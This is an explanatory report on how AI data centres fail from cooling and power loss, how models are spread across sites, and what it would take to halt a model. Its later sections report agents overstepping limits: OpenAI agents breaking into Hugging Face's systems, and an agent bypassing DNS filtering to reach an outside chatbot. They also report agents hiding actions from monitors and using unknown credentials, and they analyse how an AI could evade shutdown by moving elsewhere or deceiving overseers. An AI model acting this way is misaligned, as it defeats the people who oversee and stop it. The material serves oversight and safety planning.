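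The best-known cooling failure was caused by cold weather in November 2025. Staff and contractors at a CyrusOne data centre in Aurora, near Chicago, did not follow the procedure for draining cooling towers before a freeze, and the cooling system became overloaded. CME Group, whose derivatives exchange runs there, said the first repair attempts made the problem worse and caused several chillers to fail. Its markets were down for more than 10 hours, although the building never lost power, according to Energy Connects' *CME Data Center Outage Caused by Human Error, CyrusOne Says* (2025).

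CME had time to react before the halt. CyrusOne first told clients about problems at 4:19 a.m., according to a confidential analysis cited in Bloomberg's *CME Data Center Woes Started 12 Hours Before Markets Opened* (2025). CME announced the halt more than 16 hours later, based on the time given by Doherty, Almeida and colleagues (2025). It had a backup site near New York but did not switch to it because it expected a short outage, based on the information it had (Insurance Journal, 2025).

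In May 2026, several cooling units failed at the same time in an Amazon Web Services data hall in Northern Virginia, and racks shut down from the heat. InfoQ's *Coinbase Postmortem Reveals How a Localized AWS Failure Triggered a Multi-Hour Trading Outage* (2026) reports that this stopped nearly all trading on the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. SingleStore's *AWS Outage May 2026* says that cooling took more than 20 hours to return to normal and that the event physically damaged hardware. SingleStore sells database software for surviving such outages, so its account of the damage needs some caution. Quartz (2026) reports that Amazon's other groups of data centres in the region were unaffected.

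In early 2026, winter weather disrupted the liquid cooling at OpenAI's Abilene campus and forced several buildings offline for days, according to Tom's Hardware, relaying Bloomberg. This is the only one of these cases at a large AI site, and the least well documented. Another Tom's Hardware article reports that only two of the campus's eight buildings were running AI work in March, so some of the affected buildings may have been empty or still in testing. It is unclear how much computing OpenAI lost.

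Cooling failures appear to be less common than power failures. An energy infrastructure lawyer called them "even rarer" than full outages (Futurism's *In Irony-Soaked Incident, Amazon Data Center Shuts Down Due to High Temperatures*). Donnellan and colleagues found in their survey that power was the main cause of damaging outages. But the lawyer was speaking in 2025 about data centres in general. AI sites have denser racks and newer equipment, and Malik reports that the rapid power swings of AI computing are wearing out cooling systems as well as batteries.

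### Cooling and power as limits on running time

| What stops | What still works | Time before chips slow down or stop |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grid power, at a site with full backup | Everything, on generators | 24–48 hours, or longer with fuel deliveries |
| Chillers | Pumps and stored water | Minutes |
| Pumps for the cold plates | Nothing that removes much heat | About 30 seconds or less |
| Water supply to cooling towers | Towers, until the stored water runs out | Depends on the tanks |
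| Part of the cooling, on a very hot day | The rest of the cooling | No fixed limit at reduced load |

Operators can store enough diesel for two days, but they have no comparable way to store cooling. Absorbing 100 MW of heat for 24 hours would take about 206,000 cubic metres of water, or more than 80 Olympic pools, if the water warmed by 10 K. Backup cooling therefore depends on machines that keep running, and those machines need power. If all cooling fails, a site can keep operating for minutes at most, even if it has plenty of fuel.

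When a site loses only part of its cooling, the operator can choose which chips to keep running, as Google did at first in London. If it can still remove half the heat, it can run about half the chips indefinitely, so one model could keep running on a small part of a damaged site.

Overheating is also a poor way to stop a model on purpose. It affects every job in the hall, it can destroy equipment, and the undamaged machines can start again once they cool. In a planned shutdown, staff would stop the chips first and leave the pumps running until the remaining heat was gone.

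## Spreading a model over many sites

A power or cooling failure stops the computing at one site, but the companies with the largest models use many sites. They spread a model in four ways. One job can run across several buildings on a campus, or across campuses hundreds of kilometres apart. Replicas of the finished model can answer users from many regions. Copies of the weights can be stored without using any chips. These arrangements need very different amounts of communication, which largely determines what happens when a site fails.

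| What the company spreads | Connection it needs | If one site fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One job over several buildings on a campus | The campus's own high-speed network | The job usually stops and restarts from a checkpoint |
| One training run over distant campuses | Dedicated fibre, or a slower link if the sites synchronise less often | The run stops or continues, depending on the method |
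| Replicas over many regions | The public internet | Other replicas take over, if they have room |
| Stored copies of the weights | None, once the copy exists | The other copies are unaffected |

### The network inside a campus

A model consists of many layers of arithmetic, one after another. In a common arrangement, the chips that run a replica share the work of every layer and exchange partial results before starting the next one. At its Fairwater sites, Microsoft gives the 72 GPUs in a rack 1.8 terabytes a second of bandwidth for these exchanges. Between racks, each GPU has an Ethernet connection of 800 gigabits a second (Gbit/s), or 0.1 terabytes a second.

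Distance adds delay, because light takes about 5 microseconds to travel one kilometre in optical fibre. Suppose a model has 100 layers and its chips exchange results twice per layer, so producing one word takes 200 exchanges in a row. Two metres of cable between chips adds only 2 microseconds per word, though switches add more. If the chips were 1,100 km apart, the delay would be 200 × 5.5 milliseconds, or 1.1 seconds per word. A replica therefore stays within one rack or a few neighbouring racks.

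A campus is small enough for one training job to use several buildings. Data Center Frontier's *Inside Microsoft’s Global AI Infrastructure* describes the Fairwater site in Wisconsin as three buildings on 315 acres (1.3 square kilometres) that work as a single supercomputer. Light crosses a site of that size in 5 to 10 microseconds. But extra buildings add little protection against failures, because a job that uses all three normally stops if one of them fails, and the buildings may share a substation or a gas pipeline.

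### Fibre between campuses

Microsoft's Wisconsin and Atlanta campuses are roughly 700 miles (1,100 km) apart, according to Data Center Frontier's *Microsoft’s Fairwater Atlanta and the Rise of the Distributed AI Supercomputer*. Light would take about 5.5 milliseconds to travel that far through a straight cable, and it takes longer in practice because real cables follow less direct routes.

Training can tolerate this delay if each campus has a complete copy of the model, because the campuses then exchange updates only once per step. Each campus first adds up the updates from its own chips, so only one set has to cross the long link. For Meta's model with two trillion weights, that is 2 TB, or 16 terabits. Over a link of 10 terabits a second (Tbit/s), the exchange takes:

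- 16 Tbit ÷ 10 Tbit/s = 1.6 seconds, before any overhead

That is about 300 times as long as the light takes to travel the link, so the link's capacity matters much more than its length. If a training step takes 20 seconds, as at Meta, the exchange adds 8% to the step time. If a step took one second, the exchange would more than double it. Software can hide some of the delay by sending the first results while the chips are still calculating the rest.

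| Capacity of the link | Time to send 2 TB |
| --- | --- |
| 10 Tbit/s | 1.6 seconds |
| 800 Gbit/s | 20 seconds |
| 100 Gbit/s | 2 minutes 40 seconds |
| 5 Gbit/s | 53 minutes |

Using more sites takes more capacity. If *n* sites pass their updates around a ring, each has to send 2(*n* − 1)/*n* times the size of the updates. This factor is 1 for two sites and 1.75 for eight, so going from two sites to eight raises the time from 1.6 seconds to 2.8.

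Large companies can obtain this much capacity. One pair of fibres can carry tens of terabits a second, because the equipment sends many colours of light through it at once. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) suggest in *Distributed and Decentralised Training* that the large amount of unused fibre across the United States could connect distant data centres. Microsoft says it added 120,000 fibre miles in a year for its dedicated AI network. That total is the combined length of every strand, so the cables themselves cover a shorter distance. A single 100-strand cable between Wisconsin and Atlanta would account for 70,000 fibre miles.

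### Synchronising less often

Sites with slower links can still train together if they combine their work less often. The best-known method is DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication, which Google researchers introduced in 2023. It works as follows:

1. Every site starts with the same weights and trains on its own share of the text for *H* steps, without contacting the others.
2. Each site calculates how far its weights have moved from the starting point.
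3. The sites average these changes.
4. A second optimiser applies the average to the starting weights. It has momentum, meaning that part of each earlier change carries over into the next.
5. Every site continues from the new shared weights.

The average data rate falls in proportion to *H*. For 2 TB of updates and 20-second steps, it is 16,000 Gbit ÷ (*H* × 20 seconds):

| Steps between synchronisations | Average data rate |
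| --- | --- |
| 1 | 800 Gbit/s |
| 24 | 33 Gbit/s |
| 500 | 1.6 Gbit/s |

Kryś and colleagues report that methods of this kind often synchronise up to 500 times less frequently. At that interval, even the two-trillion-weight model would need no more capacity than a good commercial internet connection provides.

The original method sends all the updates in one burst. Google's newest version, described in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush, Donchev and colleagues, 2026), divides the model into 24 fragments and sends one at every step while the chips keep calculating. For the example model, that would be about 83 GB per step. The researchers could also shorten each number in the updates from 16 bits to 4 with little loss of quality, but at 2 bits the model became much worse.

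According to Google's public summary of the work, *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), training across eight data centres needs 198 Gbit/s with the conventional method and 0.84 Gbit/s with the new one. Both figures come from a simulation of a small model with five billion weights. The lower figure includes the effect of the 4-bit compression. Without it, the new method needs 3.3 Gbit/s, one-sixtieth of the conventional figure.

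Training in separate groups appears to have little effect on quality at the sizes Google tested. A model with nine billion weights trained in eight groups averaged 68.0 on text tests and 55.3 on tests with images, compared with 67.8 and 56.2 for conventional training. But a smaller model did slightly worse with 16 groups. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) describes it as a general weakness that, for the same amount of computing, quality falls as the number of groups or the interval between synchronisations grows.

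These experiments are also far smaller than a leading model's training run. According to *Accelerating Sharded Data Parallelism at Scale with Federated Learning* (2026), the first DiLoCo models had 60 to 400 million weights, and a later project called Photon reached seven billion on up to five sites on different continents, each with at most two GPUs. Google has since trained a model with 12 billion weights across four regions of the United States, over links of 2 to 5 Gbit/s. Meta's two-trillion-weight model is about 170 times the size of Google's.

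Google's summary says the 12-billion-weight model was trained more than 20 times faster than with conventional synchronisation. The paper calls the comparison "somewhat contrived", because a company planning conventional training across regions would have reserved faster links in advance. The run was also about as fast as one with all the chips in a single data centre, which is a more useful comparison. Miller (2026), in *Google Explores Distributed AI Training*, still describes the method as research.

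### When a site drops out of a training run

In conventional training, losing one campus stops the others, at least until the software reorganises the run. Decoupled DiLoCo removes this dependence. A central program, the syncer, collects updates from the groups of chips and sends back the combined result. It leaves out any missing group and can continue with an update from only one.

Douillard and colleagues tested this by simulating 1.2 million chips that each fail once a year, or one failure every 26 seconds across the system. With eight groups, the system spent 88% of its time on useful work. With conventional training, the figure was 58% if training could continue on the machines that still worked, and 27% if it could not. Google's public summary shows only the 27%. The real experiments used thousands of chips, so the results for a million depend on the simulation being realistic.

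This design makes a run harder to stop because each group holds a complete copy of the unfinished model. A group that returns after a long failure gets a fresh copy of the weights and the optimiser's records from a healthy group. If eight sites each held one group, closing seven would slow training a great deal, but the eighth could continue it.

Cutting the links between the sites would not stop the chips either. In the published algorithm, groups never wait for the syncer, so one that lost contact would keep training its own copy. Stopping the syncer, which runs on ordinary processors, would have much the same effect. The groups could no longer combine their work, but their chips would keep running until someone stopped them.

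The list of sites can also change during a training run. Google tested a run with four permanent groups of chips and up to 12 temporary ones that joined when their chips would otherwise have been idle. At the largest size, this cut the training time by 38% for the same amount of computing. An authority with a week-old list of sites might therefore miss some.

### What the developers have disclosed

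Kryś and colleagues, citing OpenAI and Google, report that the companies have already used several data centres to train two leading models, GPT-4.5 and Gemini 1.5. The distances between those data centres are not public. Training would have been much easier if they were close together than if they were half a continent apart.

Microsoft has been the most open about its plans. Its *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* describes a network of sites that supports a single training job, and lists OpenAI among the users. The company chose distant locations because land and power were easier to find there. Mark Russinovich, chief technology officer for Azure, says that training now needs several data centres, and that "nobody's really run into that problem yet" because nobody had reached this scale.

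That remark is hard to reconcile with GPT-4.5 and Gemini 1.5, unless he meant training across distant regions. Microsoft's announcements describe what the network can do but do not name a model that the two campuses trained together. They are good evidence that the company has invested heavily in multi-site training, but weaker evidence of how well it works.

Kryś and colleagues distinguish multi-site training from decentralised training, in which volunteers or small companies contribute computers and nobody is in overall charge. In a multi-site run at Google or Microsoft, one company still coordinates everything and can order a halt. They also warn that someone could divide a run among several cloud companies to stay below a legal limit on computing, since no single provider would see the total. Traffic between the parts is harder to recognise when they synchronise less often.

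### How requests reach a replica

Serving a model needs much less communication than training it. A 1,000-word answer is about 6 kilobytes, so a 10 Gbit/s link could in principle carry 200,000 of them a second. Users can therefore reach a model over the public internet.

When a user sends a request, the domain name system (DNS) turns the service's name into a network address. The address usually leads to a load balancer, which passes each request to a replica with free capacity. The load balancer also sends regular test messages, called health checks, to the machines behind it. If a machine stops answering, the load balancer sends its requests elsewhere, which is called failover. A replica that takes over a conversation has to process the earlier messages again, which delays the next answer.

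Failover works only if the remaining regions have enough spare capacity. If a service has three equal regions, each two-thirds full, and one fails, the other two have just enough capacity for the whole load. If each was 80% full, the load would be 2.4 times the capacity of one region. The two remaining regions couldn't carry all of it, and about 17% of requests would have to wait or fail. With ten regions, each could run at 90% and the service could still handle the loss of one. Spreading a service over more regions therefore reduces the idle hardware it needs, which is an incentive to do so because AI chips are expensive.

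An operator that needs more capacity can start more replicas. Sending 2 TB of weights to a new region takes about 27 minutes over a 10 Gbit/s link, and many companies will already have a copy nearby. Finding idle chips is harder, but the operator could also take chips from training or from another model.

Training and serving can also compete for the network when they share infrastructure. *Not Every Sync Is Safe* (2026) proposes a scheduler that allows a synchronisation only when measurements indicate that users will not notice.

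If an authority closed one region without setting the operator's software to stop serving the model, the load balancers would send the requests to the other regions, as they would after a breakdown.

### One model, several cloud companies

A model may also run on the computers of several companies. Anthropic wrote in September 2025 that it served its Claude models through its own service as well as Amazon's Bedrock and Google Cloud's Vertex AI. It used chips from Amazon, Google and NVIDIA. Two months later it announced that Microsoft would also offer Claude, which made the models available from all three of the largest cloud companies.

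OpenAI also depends on more than one company, since it uses Microsoft's Fairwater network as well as Oracle's chips in Abilene.

A cloud company that lists a model in its catalogue may pass requests on to the developer's own servers instead of running the model itself. A list of regions where customers can use a model does not show how many replicas are in each. Developers rarely publish that number, and it changes with demand. Only the operators therefore know all the machines running a model, although outsiders can count the companies that sell it.

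Using several providers protects a model against a failure at any one of them. A customer with accounts at two cloud companies can switch between them, though not always automatically. The protection is weaker if both providers rent space in the same building or depend on the same outside service.

### A shared control system: AWS in October 2025

Cloud companies divide each region into availability zones, groups of data centres with separate power and cooling. The outage in Northern Virginia on 19 and 20 October 2025 affected all the zones of Amazon's region there, although no building lost power. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains that the fault began in software that manages DNS entries for DynamoDB, a database on which many other Amazon services rely.

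Three copies of the program that updates these entries ran independently in three zones. One copy fell behind and wrote an old plan over a newer one. Another copy then deleted the old plan because it was out of date. This left the directory entry empty, so programs could no longer find the database. As with the backup controllers at Google's UK data centre, the spare copies ran the same logic, so they did not protect against a flaw in it.

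Engineers restored the entry after about two and a half hours, but the disruption lasted another 12 hours. A system that tracks Amazon's servers had lost its registrations for many of them. It tried to renew so many at once that some expired before it finished, and it made no progress until engineers limited the incoming work and restarted parts of the system.

Failover then made things worse. New virtual machines went into service before their network settings had arrived, so they failed health checks. This caused the load balancers to remove working capacity, and engineers eventually had to turn off automatic failover.

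Some effects of the outage reached other regions. Customers of Amazon's Redshift database worldwide lost one way of logging in for about an hour and a half, because that method depended on a service in Virginia. The Pragmatic Engineer's *How AWS deals with a major outage* reports that thousands of sites and apps crashed or slowed down, including Signal and Snapchat.

Virtual machines that were already running stayed healthy throughout. Replicas of an AI model on such machines could have kept computing, even if users had trouble reaching them, but the operator would have struggled to add new ones. It might also have struggled to stop the old ones, because servers that had lost their registration could not process further changes of state, which AWS says include shutdowns. An operator that relies on the cloud's control system to halt a model needs another way to halt it when that system fails.

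### Several zones at once: the Gulf in March 2026

AWS confirmed in early March 2026 that drone strikes had damaged three of its data centres, two in the United Arab Emirates and one in Bahrain. w.media's *Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes* quotes the company's status report, which described two of the three zones in the Emirates as "significantly impaired". The third zone was working normally, but some services there had problems because they depended on the other two.

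A region with three zones can usually survive the loss of one. If each zone was two-thirds full and two were lost, the last zone could carry only half of the work. The rest would have to stop or move elsewhere, even if there were no hidden dependencies. *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* (Christian, 2026) concludes that the usual redundancy failed because the damage affected several sites at once.

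The outages affected banking and payments (Kahn, *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, 2026). AWS expected a prolonged recovery because of the physical damage (Bloomberg, *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain*, 2026). It advised customers to move their work to other regions (Tech Newsday, *Drone strikes hit AWS data centres in UAE*, 2026).

An AI model is easier to move to another site than a bank's computer systems are. A replica needs suitable chips and the weights, which are identical everywhere, while a bank needs its latest customer records and may be legally required to keep them in the country. A model that already had replicas on other continents could lose all its sites in the Gulf and remain available to most of its users, though those in or near the Gulf might wait slightly longer for an answer.

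### Data in one place: Daejeon in September 2025

On 26 September 2025, a battery fire at a South Korean government data centre in Daejeon took more than 600 public systems offline, many of them for weeks. The government had other data centres, but many of the systems had no working duplicate there.

The fire also destroyed an online drive where civil servants kept their work files. It held about 858 TB and had no backup outside the building. Officials said the drive was too large to copy.

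A model's weights are much easier to protect because they are far smaller. The drive destroyed in the Daejeon fire could have held more than 400 copies of a 2 TB model. A developer can cheaply keep one copy in each of several regions, and a similar fire would then destroy the chips in one building but not the model.

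## What it would take to halt one model

A model's weights can survive the loss of any one building, and replicas elsewhere can keep serving users. Deliberately halting a model therefore takes more than shutting down one site, and how much more depends on which of the model's activities must stop.

### Five different goals

Someone who wants to "shut down" a model may have any of five goals in mind.

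| Goal | What it requires | Who has to cooperate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pause a training run | Ending the jobs, ideally after saving a checkpoint | The developer |
| Prevent the run from restarting | Control of every checkpoint and of the software that starts jobs | The developer and anyone else with a checkpoint |
| Reduce a service | Fewer replicas, tighter limits on use or fewer features | The developer or a cloud company |
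| Stop every replica | A complete list of the machines running the model, and a block on new replicas | Every company that hosts it |
| Keep anyone from running the weights again | Deleting or locking every copy | Everyone who has a copy |

Developers often pause training runs, as ByteDance's thousands of manual restarts show. Preventing a restart is harder, because somebody has to control the checkpoints and the permission to start jobs for as long as the ban lasts. A late checkpoint is also nearly a finished model, so anyone who has one could run it without finishing the training.

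A service can lose much of its capacity and keep running. OpenAI once accidentally cut many of its own servers off from the network when a routine operating system update removed the routes they used. ChatGPT's error rate peaked at about 35%, and availability of the API, which other companies' software uses, dropped to 75%, so most requests apparently still got an answer.

Staff have no such margin when they need to stop every replica. If a model has 1,000 replicas and they stop 99% of them, the remaining ten can still do a lot of work.

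Keeping the weights out of use is the hardest goal, because nobody can prove that no other copy exists. Encryption helps, since destroying the key to an encrypted copy has the same effect as deleting it. But the chips have to decrypt the weights to run the model, so someone with enough access could take a decrypted copy.

In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) instead ask separately whether authorities can restrict training, inference and post-training, which is further training that changes how a finished model behaves. They note that if a dangerous model already exists, limits on new training matter less and authorities have to concentrate on inference.

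A full halt, of training and serving alike, combines several of the five goals.

### How an operator stops a model

An orderly stop mostly uses the software that manages the model every day. In general terms, it has five steps:

1. Staff block new jobs. The software normally replaces any replica that fails, so if they ended the replicas first, new ones would start.
2. They withdraw access, which means turning off customers' keys and any credentials that let the model use tools or reach the internet.
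3. They end the running jobs. A training run saves a checkpoint, and replicas finish the answers they are writing.
4. They lock the weights by removing permission to read them from storage.
5. They power down the servers in groups and leave the cooling on until the heat is gone.

The first four steps could take minutes at a company with good records. Powering down the servers is not strictly necessary, because a server with no job isn't running the model, but it prevents a software fault from restarting a job.

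In an emergency, staff could skip the checkpoint and lose perhaps half an hour of training. They would also withdraw access first, particularly if the model was acting as an agent. An agent is a program that calls a model repeatedly and carries out the model's instructions, such as running code. The program may run on an ordinary computer far from the AI chips. Stopping the replicas leaves it without new instructions, but scripts it has already started elsewhere keep running.

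If several cloud companies host the model, each has to take these steps. If a company's control software fails, as Amazon's did in October 2025, staff at the site can open the breakers that feed the racks.

### OpenAI's stops and pauses in 2026

The best evidence so far of what a developer can stop by itself comes from an incident at OpenAI. In July 2026, agents running on its models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. On 27 June, a monitoring tool had flagged suspicious activity, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Responders traced it to agents that were using an improvised message board to move through the network. OpenAI could have stopped the evaluation then, but on-call staff did not think the problem was serious enough.

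OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes what the company did afterwards. The company immediately paused its most advanced models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. Engineers reviewed the workloads one at a time before letting them resume. The company also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts. That pause lasted two weeks and applied to the latest models the company planned to release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer.

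OpenAI admits that the new security work brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Monitoring alone requires about 20% more computing power than the monitored work would use by itself. OpenAI accepted these burdens voluntarily while competing with other companies, though only after a public incident.

If monitoring finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, OpenAI also gives staff 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. CyberScoop describes this pause as automatic.

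On 20 September, an agent in a training run that was supposed to have no live internet access reached a public chatbot through a gap in the DNS filtering. Monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026). Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, which draws on OpenAI's report, adds that the failure caused confusion about whether the run should have stopped. Staff stopped the run by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert. That is about five times the half hour allowed in August, if the rule covered this alert.

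OpenAI then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The pause lasted 11 days, and training resumed on 1 October after changes that included better shutdown systems, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The company said it would not resume training the model involved.

These events show that a developer can stop its own research work across many jobs for days, but none was a full halt. Only training and internal use resumed in October, so the public service had apparently continued throughout. OpenAI itself decided when to restart, and its promise about the September model is backed only by its word.

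METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, checked some of OpenAI's safeguards and found several weaknesses in its internal systems earlier in 2026. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

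### The argument for pulling the plug

The popular argument that people can always pull the plug has five premises:

1. Somebody knows which machines run the model.
2. Those machines need a continuous supply of power and cooling.
3. Somebody can cut off that supply.
4. They can do so before the system moves elsewhere or does its harm.
5. The cost is acceptable.

The argument holds only if all five premises are true. If each had an independent 90% chance of being true, there would be a 59% chance that all five were. The real probabilities vary a great deal from case to case, so it is more useful to ask when each premise is true.

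A model's machines are easiest to identify during a large training run, because the run fills a site that is visible in satellite images and the developer's software records which chips it uses. They are harder to trace when the model is serving users. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a report from Brown University, points out that the sites able to run a model are smaller, less visible and more numerous than those able to train it. A developer that has licensed the weights to another company may also not know which machines that company uses.

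The strongest premise is that the chips need continuous power and coolant, since they stop or slow down within a minute of losing either. But backup generators or a gas plant can replace the grid. To stop the chips at once, somebody has to cut the power inside the building, between the backup equipment and the racks.

The best argument for a physical shutdown is that site staff can open a breaker by hand, which works even if the job software has crashed or an intruder controls it. Nobody has to trust the model, its monitoring or its logs. But this method depends on people at the site who are willing to act. If they refuse, outsiders might have to force them, and Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue* (2026) reports doubts that American authorities could do this quickly.

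Cloud companies could help, because they control the machines and keep records of who uses them. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rates twenty ways to monitor, verify or enforce rules on models in use, and finds that fifteen rely on technology that a major provider already uses commercially. These ratings assume that the company running the model cooperates. The paper rates none of the twenty as adequate against an operator with the resources of a state.

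Whether people can act in time depends on what the system is doing. A large model is hard to move because monitoring could detect a transfer of terabytes, and the weights need suitable chips at the other end. Many systems would not try to move. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, caution that even a highly capable AI would not necessarily resist intervention.

The objection is that an agent can do harm much faster than it can move elsewhere. In September, OpenAI's agent needed only short text messages to get help from an outside chatbot, and stolen passwords are just as small. Cutting the power later does not undo a break-in. Colgan and colleagues also exclude from their analysis any agent that can set itself up elsewhere faster than people can detect it and order a shutdown. They write that pulling the plug is unlikely to work on such an agent.

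Barnett and colleagues call shutdown "relatively technically straightforward" if the systems are confined to data centres, and much harder if they have spread to personal computers. That seems right about the engineering, but it doesn't cover how long a shutdown would take or who else it would hurt.

### An example with five sites

Suppose a model has 1,000 replicas across five sites, which hold 30%, 25%, 20%, 15% and 10% of them. If an authority stopped the three largest sites, the model would lose 75% of its capacity, but 250 replicas would keep running. If all 1,000 had been 80% busy, those 250 could still handle about 31% of the requests at full capacity, and the operator could choose which users to serve.

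The time to halt the model at one site is a sum:

detection + decision + contact + remaining running time

Contact is the time it takes to reach somebody who can act. If a utility cuts the grid supply, the remaining running time is how long the site's stored energy lasts. If staff end the jobs, the remaining running time is a few minutes, regardless of how much fuel the site has. The model has halted only when the last site running it has stopped.

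In this example, detection takes 15 minutes and the decision takes 45, so one hour passes before shutdown begins at any site. Ending the jobs then takes five minutes.

| Site | Share of replicas | Contact | Stored energy | Time to stop if utilities cut the grid | Time to stop if staff end the jobs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 30% | 10 min | 48 h | 49 h 10 min | 1 h 15 min |
| B | 25% | 10 min | 24 h | 25 h 10 min | 1 h 15 min |
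| C | 20% | 20 min | None | 1 h 20 min | 1 h 25 min |
| D | 15% | 1 h | 10 min | 2 h 10 min | 2 h 5 min |
| E | 10% | 3 h | 36 h | 40 h | 4 h 5 min |

Cutting grid power would take more than two days to halt the model, because site A has the most fuel. After three hours, 65% of the replicas would still be running. If site A had its own gas plant, cutting grid power might never halt the model.

When staff end the jobs, the full halt takes about four hours, and the smallest site, site E, is now the slowest. Only 10% of the replicas are still running after two hours and five minutes, but waiting for site E doubles the total time. If the authority could reach site E in ten minutes, the halt would take two hours less. Better detection could save at most 15 minutes.

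The decision may take much longer than 45 minutes. If it took two and a half hours, about as long as OpenAI needed in September to act on an acknowledged alert, the full halt would take almost six hours. OpenAI was dealing with one training run under its own control, while this example needs agreement across five sites. In June, OpenAI's staff decided not to stop at all, so preparation at the sites would not have helped.

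The order of the steps matters too. If the authority closed the sites one by one, the work could move to those still open. It would be better to block new replicas and outgoing transfers of weights everywhere before ending the first job. In four hours, a single 10 Gbit/s link can carry nine copies of a 2 TB model.

### The cost to everyone else

In a shared building, how much other work a power cut stops depends on how the target model's work is arranged. The 100 MW site from the earlier example has about 690 racks in 43 pods of 16, and we assume that the model uses 69 racks.

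- If staff end the model's jobs, no other rack has to stop.
- If the 69 racks are next to each other, they fill most of five pods. Cutting the power to those pods also stops 11 other racks.
- If they are scattered at random, about 35 of the 43 pods contain at least one. Cutting the power to those pods stops about 490 other racks.
- Cutting the power to the whole site stops about 620 other racks.

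Renting 490 racks of AI chips costs roughly $110,000 an hour at the rate Anthropic has reportedly agreed to pay in West Virginia. The harm to the people who use them could be far greater, judging by the outages at CME's exchange and the London hospital trust. A sudden power cut also leaves damage to repair, as it did in Google's UK outage.

Warning the other customers would let them save or move their work. But it would delay the shutdown, and an operator could not easily warn hundreds of customers without the news getting out.

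Halting the model would also disrupt its users' work. Some companies build a model into customer service or software development, and a hospital might use one to write up patient notes. For a moderate risk, it could therefore make sense to reduce the service first, for instance by turning off the model's tools, and stop every replica only if that failed.

Whether this disruption is acceptable depends on the alternative. Stopping other people's work on 620 racks for a day would be a poor response to a model that gives rude answers, but easy to justify if the model were attacking hospitals and nobody could stop it any other way.

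### The six-rung ladder

Colgan and colleagues arrange the possible responses to an out-of-control AI in six steps. Cutting grid power comes last because they consider it the least precise and most costly.

| Rung | Action | Who acts | Why it might fail |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Detect and monitor | Developer or the company using the model | The AI hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely |
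| 2 | Disconnect it from networks and revoke its credentials voluntarily | Developer, cloud company | It has accounts that nobody knows about |
| 3 | Shut down the model | Developer | Copies run on machines the developer does not control |
| 4 | Shut down the facility | Data centre operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised |
| 5 | Force a network disconnection | Network companies, operators of shared buildings | One missed connection is enough to defeat it, and legal powers are untested or unsuitable |
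| 6 | Disconnect the site from the grid | Utility, grid operator, government | Backup power keeps it running, or the AI uses computers abroad |

The lower rungs are quicker because fewer people have to agree. On the first three, a developer can often act alone, through software its staff use every day. Shutting down a facility requires reaching the people who run it, and forcing a network disconnection may involve many companies. The lower rungs are also more precise, because software can pick out one model's jobs or accounts. A breaker affects everything on its circuit, and a utility may only be able to disconnect the entire site.

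The order of these steps isn't strict. Monitoring doesn't stop a model by itself, but every later step depends on somebody noticing a problem. Cutting the network connections leaves the chips running, but it could prevent most of the harm an agent does to others.

Having the operator shut down the facility is also physically more effective than disconnecting it from the grid, because the operator can cut the power downstream of the batteries and generators. An authority would need to cut the grid supply mainly when the operator will not or cannot act. An operator who refuses could keep the generators running and order more diesel, so a grid cut is likely to be slowest in that case. It might work better when nobody can reach the operator, provided that the fuel runs out.

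Colgan and colleagues give four reasons why the first five rungs might all fail. The developer may be unwilling to act, or unable to because the system is acting autonomously. The AI may have turned the developer's credentials and monitoring against the developer. Or people may not agree quickly enough that they have lost control. A capable system could cause all four problems by deceiving or pressuring the people in charge, so the problems could easily happen together.

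The first two rungs already show signs of trouble. Agents in tests may have been able to evade monitoring, and they have used credentials that their operators did not know about, according to the Brown report. In the report's assessment, the case for a power cut is strongest when a moderately dangerous system runs on known machines and no developer can stop it.

### How outsiders could check a halt

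An authority that orders a halt will want evidence that it happened. The easiest test is to send the model a request. An answer proves that at least one replica is still running. If there is no answer, the public service is closed, but replicas may still be running without public access.

Power draw is more informative when a whole site has shut down. A site that normally uses 100 MW cannot run a large model on the few hundred kilowatts that lights and security systems need. An inspector would have to measure the on-site generators as well as the utility feeds. Idle servers still draw some power, so the reading falls close to zero only after staff have switched them off.

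An infrared camera could similarly show from outside whether the cooling equipment is still releasing heat. That could be useful at a site with its own power plant, where no utility meter measures the supply.

Both methods work poorly for one model at a busy site. A replica in a single 120 kW rack accounts for about 0.1% of a 100 MW load, and the load at an AI data centre can swing by 15 MW in normal use. The operator might also give the freed chips to another customer, so total power would hardly change. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) consider it difficult to tell what chips are doing from their power use if a well-resourced government is trying to hide it. Temporary access to the code would help inspectors, because they could learn what each kind of work looks like in the power readings.

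Physical inspections need no new technology. Inspectors can count the chips, install cameras and make sure declared chips stay where they are. They could also put seals on open breakers, so that nobody could restore power without leaving a trace. Barnett and colleagues rate inspections and continuous monitoring of data centres as technically ready, but give a low rating to controls built into the chips and to software that monitors or restricts the chips' use.

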